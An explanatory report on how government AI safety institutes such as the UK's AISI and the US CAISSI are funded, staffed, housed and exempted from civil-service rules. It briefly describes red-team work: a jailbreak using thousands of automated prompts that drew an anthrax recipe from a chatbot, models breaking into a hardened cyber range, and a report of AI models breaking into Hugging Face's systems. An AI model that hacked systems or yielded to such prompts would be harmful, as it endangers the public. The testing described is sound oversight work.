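# Government AI safety institutes: why they are small, technical and exempt from some civil-service rules, and how they are staffed

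## What government AI safety institutes are, and which ordinary rules they depart from

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. Governments began to set them up in 2023. The two with the longest public record are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a testing centre in the US Commerce Department, now called CAISSI, its third name. Both concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, which come almost entirely from private companies. Their staff run evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Few people can do this work, and AI companies pay them far more than governments do. So although the institutes sit inside government departments, they hire and pay some of their researchers differently from most other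 staff in those departments.

*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, gives the UK government's reasons for building the institute. Most testing of the most advanced models took place inside the companies that had built them, and nobody outside could verify the results. Tests that bear on national security also require very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold. These reasons support public testing, but a ministry could in principle have bought much of that testing from contractors. The difficulties over salaries and hiring began with the choice to employ researchers in-house. The paper justifies that choice on the grounds that a government needs its own expertise, because it cannot make effective policy on a technology it does not understand.

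The same paper gave the institute three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing foundational safety research, and passing information between companies, governments, academics and the public. Early tests were to cover how a system could help criminals or weapon-makers, harms to society such as manipulation and bias, weaknesses in the system's security, and abilities that might let it escape human control. According to the paper, the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for decisions to release one.

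### One test, from access to report

In November 2026 AISI tested an unreleased OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for its ability to break into computer networks. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), so it depends on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI confirmed that AISI had worked on a pre-release version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Second-hand dates in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* put the testing at 10 to 13 November, just before the model went on sale. If those dates are right, AISI had four days with the model, so it needed to have testers in place before the model arrived.

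An institute has to start building a test well before it needs it. AISI and the American security company SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, Diario TI reports. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, modelled on a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists its defences: separate login systems for the corporate, management and research parts of the company, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that monitors individual machines for attacks. AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design and reportedly found no complete route to the target.

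Each run started on an attacker's machine with a network connection and no login details. The model's only objective was to recover the stored, scrambled form of the password for the research network's main administrator account, and it received no advice on how to do this. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. The older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it completed, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July, failed in every run.

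AISI had not expected any public model to complete Zero Energy in 2026. Its previous landmark range, The Last Ones, simulated a small, weakly defended network with a deliberate vulnerability, and no model had completed it until April. Specialists spend months building a range to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones, then have to build a harder one when a new model completes it on every attempt. The models' attacks on Zero Energy also drew on protocol analysis, operating-system internals and cryptography, so whoever reads the logs needs a grounding in all three, and people with that grounding can also find work elsewhere.

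The published results came with many caveats, some embarrassing to AISI. A mistake in the range's router, which AISI's own review had missed, let the models reach protected internal servers from their starting machine. The models therefore began from what the institute called "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). No security team was watching the network. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work well inside the simulation, the software patches dated from before September, and the network had no cloud services, although most real companies rely on them. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the testers had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what a customer could do with the product.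 The tests showed that a model that can already reach internal servers can take over a well-built network that nobody is defending at the time, which is a serious finding but a narrower one than the headlines reported.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham received the findings before the public did. On 30 November, the day before AISI published them, he told a committee of MPs that AISI believed, but was not certain, that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). In a companion post, the NCSC used the findings to advise cutting off internet access for systems that do not need it, fixing weaknesses within hours rather than days, and taking old systems offline if nobody can patch or monitor them (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*).

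AISI made no decisions about the model. When the report appeared, GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for about two weeks, with safeguards that OpenAI said were tighter than those on the version AISI had tested. An institute like this one has influence only if ministers, companies and other agencies find its reports credible, which depends heavily on who writes them.

### From a taskforce to CAISSI

The UK institute began as a temporary team, the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 and which had become the Frontier AI Taskforce by September. It became the AI Safety Institute in November, when the UK hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The US announced its own institute that month, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as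 one group, and most general statements about "AI safety institutes" are based on descriptions of them.

Other governments soon had comparable bodies. By October 2024, Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with one, including Canada, France, and Singapore. Singapore had given the job to an existing research centre. They also counted the EU, whose AI Office differs from the rest because it regulates the whole European AI market. Cavanaugh and Camilleri counted ten countries besides the UK with a body like AISI. These totals depend on what is counted as an institute, and there are no official criteria.

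The UK and US institutes have both been renamed. In February 2025 the UK government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in AISI's name. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* reported. A year later the AI Safety Consortium also lost the word "Safety", according to The National's *US government AI oversight body removes word 'safety' from its name* (2026). The consortium, a membership group that started in 2024 with about 200 industry partners, is easily confused with the testing centre. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", an order quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. By October CAISI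 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

An administration can do this easily because the US centre has no statute of its own. In June 2026, the science committee of the House of Representatives approved a bill to give it one, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### How far the 2024 description still holds

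Araujo and colleagues found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had three features in common. They were technical government bodies, their mandate was the safety of advanced AI and left the rest of AI policy to others, and they had no regulatory powers. The researchers noted that they were describing the institutes at one point in time, and political changes in the two years since have made parts of their description out of date.

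The word "technical" fits AISI well enough, as the Zero Energy test shows. The American centre is harder to judge from outside. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a tiny division that has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research and was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. It may still do good technical work, but the public has little way to tell. "Technical" was also a loose word from the start. Japan had already announced that its institute would do no research and development, and Araujo and colleagues expected it to draw on tests from elsewhere. A government that wants only to use other people's tests needs a different and probably cheaper staff from one that wants to invent them.

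The safety mandate has shifted further. When Lutnick renamed the US centre, he kept its work on cyber, biological and chemical risks and added other tasks. According to MeriTalk, these include assessing the AI systems of foreign adversaries, tracking international competition in AI, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by other governments. The last of these is trade diplomacy. In the UK, the change of name moved the emphasis towards security, which the institute's 2023 founding paper had already covered alongside safety.

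The lack of regulatory powers has changed least. US agreements with developers remain voluntary, and so does AISI's access to models, so both depend on goodwill. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the request. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* reports that AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Access returned after 17 days. Araujo and colleagues had argued that being part of a government probably helps an institute obtain models, because a company that refuses a voluntary test may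 face a compulsory one later. That is plausible where the government can legislate for the company, but AISI's most important suppliers are American, and for those 17 days their own government's wishes counted for more.

The 2024 paper also says that the first institutes benefited from being relatively small, full of experts and "free of complicated bureaucratic procedures". It argues that procedure matters most where an agency divides up budgets, pays out welfare or makes political appointments, because there the public must be able to see that officials act fairly. An institute that does a few technical jobs has little of this work, and so avoids much of the paperwork. This is a sensible account of an institute's duties, but the benefit is a judgement, because the paper doesn't compare nimble institutes with slow ones. The claim also doesn't mean that institute staff are free of civil-service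 rules, since the paper places all three institutes inside ordinary ministries.

### The ordinary rules

Four sets of rules normally govern how a ministry hires staff. The details differ between the UK and the US, but the main ideas are the same.

A civil servant's pay depends on the grade of the post, which is a level of responsibility with a salary range, and not on what another employer might offer. Most white-collar federal employees in the US are on the General Schedule, which has fifteen grades of ten steps each. UK departments set their own pay ranges for most grades, within limits imposed by the centre of government. Grading protects equal treatment of people who do similar work and keeps managers from spending public money on favourites. But it works badly for occupations in which other employers pay several times the top of the range for the same skill.

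Departments appoint civil servants on merit, through open competition. They advertise the post, judge every applicant against the same criteria and choose the best. UK law requires this, and an independent Civil Service Commission oversees it. US agencies normally rate applicants and give preference to military veterans. The rule protects the public against patronage, in which those in power give jobs to their friends and supporters. But the process often takes months, and a candidate with an offer from a company may well accept it in the meantime.

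Nationality rules limit who may apply. The US civil service generally hires only citizens and nationals for competitive posts. The UK is more open. British, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some other groups can hold most posts, though departments reserve certain sensitive ones for UK nationals. These rules protect the state against divided loyalties in people who use its powers or handle its secrets, but they also shrink the pool of candidates in a field that recruits worldwide.

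Vetting is the last step in hiring and usually follows the job offer. Officials check a person's identity and criminal record and, for more sensitive work, their finances, foreign connections and private life. They use the results to decide which information and sites the person may access. Vetting protects secrets from people who are hostile or could be bribed or blackmailed. AI safety institutes have to protect companies' secrets as well as the state's, including unreleased models, which are among the most valuable things their developers own.

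No institute is exempt from all the ordinary civil-service rules. AISI's website describes it as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and most of its staff are civil servants. CAISI is a unit of the Commerce Department, and most of its staff are federal employees. The two differ from other government offices through a few specific exceptions, such as an allowance on top of the graded salary or permission to appoint someone without a full open competition. Each exception loosens one rule and leaves the others in force, so a researcher who draws the allowance still has a grade, and one appointed without a full open competition still has to pass vetting.

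## Deciding what the institute does and how large it should be

A government needs exceptions to its hiring rules only if it wants to employ AI researchers itself, so it has to decide first which work the institute's own staff must do, and then how many people that work needs. The UK and the US both chose to employ testers, gave them no legal power over companies, and kept the teams small.

### Why employ the testers at all

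AI companies know far more about their models than officials do. A minister without technical staff can read a company's safety report but can't tell whether the tests in it were hard enough. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* that the government was building its own scientific capability so that it could understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact".

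An institute closes only part of that gap. The AI Security Institute claims on its website to have privileged access to companies' development approaches. But according to a New York Times article that The Indian Express carried in May 2026, its researchers do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created. If both statements are true, the privileged access stops well short of the details of training. The staff can, however, attack a model to see what information they can get out of it. In one example from the article, four of them tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax as a weapon. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until the chatbot produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe.

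Judging whether such a recipe would work takes knowledge of weapons, and governments classify much of it. In May 2026 the US centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that the agreements allow tests in classified environments and let evaluators from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security. Contractors can hold security clearances too, so the testers don't have to be civil servants. But a government that buys its most sensitive tests from a private firm must tell the firm what it is most worried about, and the firm may also work for AI companies.

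Ministers also need advice quickly. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public for fear that it could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its findings six days later, and The Indian Express describes it as the only government body outside the US that had access. AISI may have had the model before the announcement, so the six days don't measure how long the testing took. But a department that had to write a specification and invite bids for the testing would hardly have started by then. *Director AISI*, a job advert from June 2026, lists duties that include timely advice to ministers and support for decisions in "time-critical and high-risk contexts". At that time, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's adviser on AI.

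Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created the institute, makes a different argument, that companies can't be left "to mark their own homework". Some AI companies do invite independent firms to check their safety practices, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit what those firms see and can stop using them. This is a good argument for a tester whom the companies neither choose nor pay, but that tester could be an outside firm on a government contract. The government's need for rapid advice and for its own understanding is a stronger argument for an in-house team, since both are hard to buy once a crisis has begun.

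### The alternatives

A government could instead license several private testing firms, require every frontier developer to use one, and keep only a small office to supervise them. The firms could pay market salaries and hire whom they liked, so the government would avoid most of its difficulties with pay and recruitment. Two members of the US House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, have drafted a similar bill. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the US centre would license and oversee independent verification organisations. Developers would need a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations.

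Both governments already pay outside organisations for some of the work. SpecterOps helped AISI build Zero Energy. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, through a partnership with the US centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). AISI also runs the Alignment Project, which has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams.

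Contracting out can reduce the number of researchers a government employs, but probably not to zero, because the supervising office needs some of the same scarce experts to tell a good test from a bad one. If developers choose and pay their auditors, the office must also notice when an auditor is too lenient with a client. In the UK, the private market would need public money to grow, and *Budget Bytes*, a commentary by the technology trade association techUK, notes that the roadmap for trusted third-party assurance has no dedicated funding line.

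Unlike AISI, an existing regulator has legal powers and knows its industry. In October 2025 a member of the House of Lords asked whether the government would give AISI binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government, made no commitment to do so and said that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use, where data-protection, competition and equality law already apply (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, 2025). For many harms this is clearly right. In May 2026 Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, complained in the Commons that AISI's pre-release analysis had not stopped Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Narayan answered that a number of those instances were already illegal, according to Westminster Brief's record of the debate. A body that can enforce the law is more useful against that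 kind of harm than a laboratory that measures what models can do.

Point-of-use regulation works less well for a general-purpose model that can help someone break into a network or make a weapon, because the danger exists before anyone puts the model to a particular use and no single regulator is responsible for it. If each regulator hired its own evaluators, they would all compete for the same few people. A central team would avoid this. Obernolte has suggested that such a team do the evaluations, which would then serve as a "regulatory toolbox for our sectoral regulators" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*).

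National laboratories have scientists with security clearances, secure buildings and decades of weapons research, so no new institute could soon match them on biological or nuclear weapons. The US Department of Energy also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, and Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the centre to the department. But understanding how a pathogen behaves is a different skill from extracting information about it from a language model, and a laboratory would have to compete with AI companies for people with the second skill, just as an institute does. So far the institutes have employed the AI specialists and borrowed the weapons specialists, which the US does through its taskforce. In the UK, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* names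 the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre as partners.

### Why most institutes cannot compel companies

The UK institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and was running by the end of that year. Ministers could start at once because they asked companies for access to their models instead of legislating. An act of Parliament would have taken longer, and ministers would have had to define which models it covered and what counted as failing a test before officials had much experience of testing. The US institute also began by relying on agreements with companies.

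Ministers also argue that companies cooperate more when testing is voluntary than they would under a legal duty. In a March 2026 answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan said that close collaboration with industry makes information sharing possible, and that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed many weaknesses found by AISI before releasing their models. Edwards reports that American developers frequently give the US centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. The ministers' argument is plausible, because a company that thought a tester might block its product would have a reason to hand over only what the law required. But neither country has tried compulsion, so nobody knows how much it would reduce cooperation.

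Critics reply that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation can't protect the public from a company that refuses to cooperate. In the May debate another MP cited warnings that AI could pose risks on a par with nuclear weapons, and asked when the government would move to enforceable standards. Dodds asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. In October 2026 Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies the effects of AI on society, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plan contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. She said that even the duty to report incidents was only under consideration, and that it might fall on the operators of essential services instead of the AI companies. In the US, Transformer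 complains that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally obliged to listen to the centre's experts.

These critics differ in what they ask for. A right to test models before release would require companies to allow testing that they now allow voluntarily, but companies would still decide whether to release. A right to block releases would make the institute a regulator, with appeals, lawyers and a much larger staff. Alex Sobel MP introduced a private member's bill in September 2026 that goes further and would ban artificial superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

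The original excuse for having no powers, that ministers didn't yet know what to require, was fair in 2023 but has weakened. By May 2026 the US centre alone had completed more than 40 evaluations, enough experience to draft at least a right of access. A British right of access could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but it would not have overridden the White House's request that September. Narayan came close to admitting this after access returned. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that a country which relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

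### What the institutes cost

The AI Security Institute reports funding of £66 million per financial year. A September 2026 Mint column says the government gave it £240 million in 2025. That sum must cover several years, because it would last a little over three and a half years at £66 million a year.

The October 2026 Budget added £120 million to AISI's funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives no period for this money, although it spreads another body's £23 million over three years. If AISI's £120 million also covers three years, its annual budget will rise from £66 million to about £106 million. Over four years, it would rise to £96 million. It would reach £186 million only if AISI had to spend the whole £120 million in one year.

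Another figure, £360 million of government money, comes from the New York Times article, which doesn't break it down. It can't include the new money, because the article appeared five months before the Budget. The match with the sum of £240 million and £120 million is therefore a coincidence.

The US centre received $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Roll Call gives the amount as a ceiling, "up to $10 million". Transformer puts the year's total at about $15 million by including a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving agencies' technology.

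Published comparisons of the two institutes' funding disagree because some include the loan and others don't. The New York Times article converts £360 million to about $480 million, or $1.33 to the pound. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted the new £120 million to $161 million in October, or $1.34. At either rate, AISI's £66 million is about $88 million. That is 5.9 times the centre's $15 million with the loan included, and Transformer accordingly writes that AISI has almost six times the centre's funding. The Associated Press leaves out the loan and puts the centre's budget at "about one-eighth" of AISI's. Without the loan, the centre has $10 million and the ratio is 8.8, so one-ninth would have been closer.

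The $15 million is a better guide to what the centre can do this year, but the $10 million better indicates how many permanent employees it can afford, because the loan will run out. Cash budgets also leave out shared resources. AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and the US centre can call on evaluators whom other agencies pay.

### How many people work there

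Figures published within three months of 2026 put AISI's staff at roughly 100, approximately 200 and around 250. The lowest is from the New York Times article in May, which refers to "roughly 100 employees". AISI's website and the June advert for a director both give over 100 *technical* staff, so the newspaper probably mistook the number of researchers and engineers for the whole workforce. The advert puts the total at approximately 200, including people in policy, operations and national security.

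The figure of 250 comes from the AI Safety Institute's advert for a *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, which closed on 6 April and still used the institute's old name. A difference in counting seems more likely than AISI losing 50 people in two months. One advert may include vacant posts, contractors or staff on loan, for example, that the other leaves out, but neither gives its counting method. The safest summary for the first half of 2026 is a little over 100 technical staff in an organisation of 200 to 250.

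AISI has at least one non-technical employee for every technical one. The deputy director's team alone handles recruitment, personnel, finance, buildings, computing, and the security of the institute's own systems. If a government wants 100 researchers and budgets for only 100 salaries, the researchers will have to do work such as procurement themselves.

Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as the US centre and almost six times the money, so it has up to twice as much per employee. If the staff comparison counts all of AISI's roughly 200 people, the US centre has fewer than 70. AISI spends some of its money on things other than its own staff, most visibly grants to outside researchers, though it doesn't say how much of the grant money comes out of the £66 million.

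### Why they are small

AISI describes itself as the world's largest government technical team working on AI safety and security, so "small" here means small compared with a ministry or a leading AI company. Four factors keep the institutes small, and governments can change some more easily than others.

The shortage of qualified people limits how large an institute can be. AISI's deputy director is responsible for recruiting researchers from AI companies and others "who would not normally be available to government", and those researchers have other offers. Higher pay can attract more of them, but enlarging the supply of experienced evaluators through training takes years.

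The person who runs an institute has to work within a budget that its funders choose. The UK gives its institute about $88 million a year, although it has a smaller economy than the US and far fewer frontier developers. The US could clearly afford the same. Its centre is small mainly because Congress has kept the appropriation at $10 million for three years in a row.

Small teams are also supposed to be faster, and AISI has made this part of its design, calling itself "a startup in the government". In its April advert, AISI sought someone who would rather leave a post empty than make a mediocre hire, so some of its staffing gaps are deliberate. This is sensible for a job in which one weak evaluator can spoil months of work, but there is little evidence that being small in itself makes an institute faster. AISI's quick report on Mythos could equally have come from good preparation and early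 access. A large institute can also divide its staff into small teams, and by June 2026 AISI was big enough to need two equal leaders, one for research and one for policy, national security and operations.

The last reason the institutes are small is that ministers give them a narrow remit. When the UK government renamed AISI, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The October 2026 Budget then gave several new jobs to other bodies. Besides the money for AISI, it included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, £70 million for a centre that looks for weaknesses in the country's computer systems, and, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate AI agents that go rogue. AISI could have grown by taking on at least some of this work. The government has kept AISI's task clear by creating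 separate bodies, but they will probably try to hire some of the same people.

The US centre, by contrast, has a growing list of duties and a fixed appropriation. According to Transformer, its duties include managing the agreements with developers, testing foreign models and, at least in theory, coordinating other federal agencies' work on AI risks. A director in this position can do every task thinly or neglect some. Narrowing the remit would help, and in January 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the centre should concentrate on technical standards, which its parent agency is good at. By the summer, however, he was talking about testing and money.

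### The July 2026 hearing

Kratsios appeared before the House science committee on 22 July 2026 to ask for money, but he also told the committee that federal research funding as a whole would fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). The day before the hearing, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

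Obernolte, a Republican, asked Kratsios whether the centre had adequate resources. FedScoop reports that Kratsios thought it could "certainly benefit from more". He said that government struggles to recruit anyone, especially experts in testing, who could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted an organisation that could attract very able people for tours of duty (limited periods of government work), and said that this "does require resources", but did not name a sum.

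Obernolte believed that the centre would need closer to $100 million a year, and said that the Hugging Face attack showed how urgent its work was. His own bill to put the centre into law provided only $20 million a year. In June he had tried to raise this to $100 million, but reports differ on how far he got. According to Roll Call and FedScoop, he offered an amendment in committee and withdrew it. According to Transformer, a procedural rule that capped the centre's funding at $20 million stopped the amendments before anyone formally introduced them. The bill left the committee with the figure still at $20 million.

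A budget of $20 million would be double the centre's appropriation but only a third more than its total for this year, including the loan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research organisation, told Transformer that with this much the centre could do roughly what it does now, "maybe a little bit better". A budget of $100 million would exceed AISI's current $88 million, though perhaps not what AISI will have once the new British money arrives. In both cases the bill would only authorise the spending. Congress provides the money through separate appropriations laws, and may provide less.

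The larger figure has support in both parties. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said in June that she would have voted for the $100 million, and after the November elections FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* (2026) described her as the committee's expected leader. But these reports mention no calculation behind Obernolte's figure, and he conceded in June that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. If that cap stays, the centre might not be able to hire many more of the people Kratsios said were hardest to recruit, even with a much larger budget.

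## Choosing where in government the institute sits

An institute takes most of its employment rules from the body that houses it. For example, Congress allows the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal hiring and pay rules. The US centre can use this permission only while it belongs to NIST. The host also affects who picks the director, who can hold back an awkward report, and who could close the institute. In 2026 the US centre lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments of AI models, neither of which required a change in the law.

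### The possible hosts

The table compares the hosts that governments have chosen. The answers for Asia and France are inferred from each host's legal form, so practice may differ.

| Host | Hiring and pay rules | Who chooses the head | Who can hold back a report | What closing it would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directorate of a ministry (UK) | Civil service, with exceptions | The department, through a civil-service competition | The department and its ministers | A decision by ministers |
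| Unit of a standards agency (US) | Federal civil service, with exceptions | The Commerce Department, subject to the White House | NIST, the department or the White House | A decision by the Commerce Secretary |
| Part of a regulator (EU) | EU staff rules | The European Commission | The Commission | A Commission decision for the office, new legislation for its legal duties |
| Public technology or research agency (Japan, Korea) | The agency's own | The agency and its ministry | The agency and its ministry | A decision by the ministry |
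| University centre (Singapore) | The university's own | The university | The university, within the terms of its grant | The end of the grant |
| Network of existing bodies (France, China) | Each member's own | Whoever coordinates the network | Each member, for its own work | The members stop cooperating |

The British arrangement puts the testers closest to ministers. A directorate has no legal identity apart from its department, so a minister could delay one of its reports, and a prime minister can merge or abolish it without asking Parliament, though none has so far. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 comparison by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, attributed the UK institute's speed to Rishi Sunak's strong support and warned that Labour's plan for binding regulation might weaken the institute's relationships with companies. Labour won the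 election, kept the institute and gave it more money. The institute has now worked under at least three prime ministers.

NIST has measured things for industry for over a century, does not regulate, and has its own procedures for reviewing what its laboratories publish. A company may well find it easier to hand an unreleased model to NIST than to a regulator. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote economic growth. Transformer reports that some members of Congress think this could conflict with the centre's safety work and have discussed the Departments of Energy, War and State as alternatives.

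The EU's AI Office is probably the hardest of these bodies to abolish, because the EU's AI Act gives it rules to enforce. It is part of DG Connect, the European Commission's department for digital policy. The Commission could reorganise the office, but someone would still have to enforce the rules until EU legislators changed the law.

This security may have made the AI Office slower to start. The Centre for Future Generations found that more than 104 days after its launch, the office had hired neither a chief scientist nor a head for its safety unit. The US institute took 74 days to hire Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as its head of AI safety, and the UK institute published a progress report within 81 days. The think tank concluded that the EU might do better to leave this work to a new scientific body and let the AI Office concentrate on enforcement. It may be right, but three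 start-up times are weak evidence. The AI Office was preparing to enforce a large new law at the time, and that workload, EU hiring rules, or both could have caused the delay.

The think tank also suggests that new institutions move faster than converted ones, but its own example of Singapore counts against this. Singapore gave the role to the Digital Trust Centre, which already existed at Nanyang Technological University. By 2024 Singapore had red-teamed a frontier model, or deliberately attacked it to find its weaknesses.

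Japan and Korea put their institutes in public bodies at arm's length from a ministry. Japan's is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which works under the economy ministry but employs its own staff, who are not civil servants. Korea's is in the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the science minister a legal basis for running a safety institute, so Korea has some of the legal backing that the US centre lacks.

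A host of this kind, or a university, can avoid many civil-service rules without asking for exceptions, and researchers will find the terms of employment familiar. Universities also expect their staff to publish. The drawback is that the institute is further from government. A minister who wants an answer overnight has to ask another organisation for it, and a university is poorly suited to tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons. Such a host would be a better fit for a country that mainly wants to develop testing methods than for one that wants its testers to brief the security services.

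France and China built their institutes as networks of existing organizations. The French government announced its institute, INESIA, in January 2025 and created no new legal body for it. Its members are the national cybersecurity agency, the computing research institute Inria, the national testing laboratory LNE and a government data-science office. They keep their own staff and rules, and officials under the prime minister and in the economy ministry coordinate them. China's equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, links universities and research institutes. A network is quick to set up because it needs no new employer, but it is easy to neglect because every member has other work and no one can hire a team for the whole network.

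*What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, a 2024 paper from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, argues that an institute inside a single department has less authority and reach. It recommends that Canada build partnerships across federal and provincial government, partly because Canadian departments find it very hard to share data. The UK and US institutes have both borrowed experts from other agencies, which partly solves the problem. But a partnership cannot make another department listen to the institute, as the US centre found in 2026.

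### The US centre in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct the centre. Within days the department replaced him with Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. A department spokesman confirmed Fall's selection to the Daily Signal, a news site (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

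Accounts of why Burns left are less openly sourced. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its technology. Transformer also writes that the White House stepped in, four days into his tenure. Mitchell's unnamed sources said that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked Fall, and a note on her article states that an earlier version described him as leaving the centre. It is therefore unclear whether the government dismissed a director or dropped a candidate who had not quite started, though in either case his background would have been easy to check beforehand.

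Fall lasted three months. In May the Commerce Department took down, without explanation, a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, according to Transformer, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. By August members of Congress were asking why. The halt cut off the centre's own findings about particular models, which outsiders most need from a government tester, though Scale AI still published its chemistry test through its partnership with the centre in October.

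The centre also counted for little in the crisis of June 2026. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes how the administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from public use, then rescinded them at the end of the month. The centre appears to have tested the technology only days before the withdrawal. Although the Commerce Department, which houses the centre, formally made the decision, Transformer concludes that the test results had little influence on it and that it came out of a struggle among people with access to the president, including the Treasury Secretary and the White House chief of staff.

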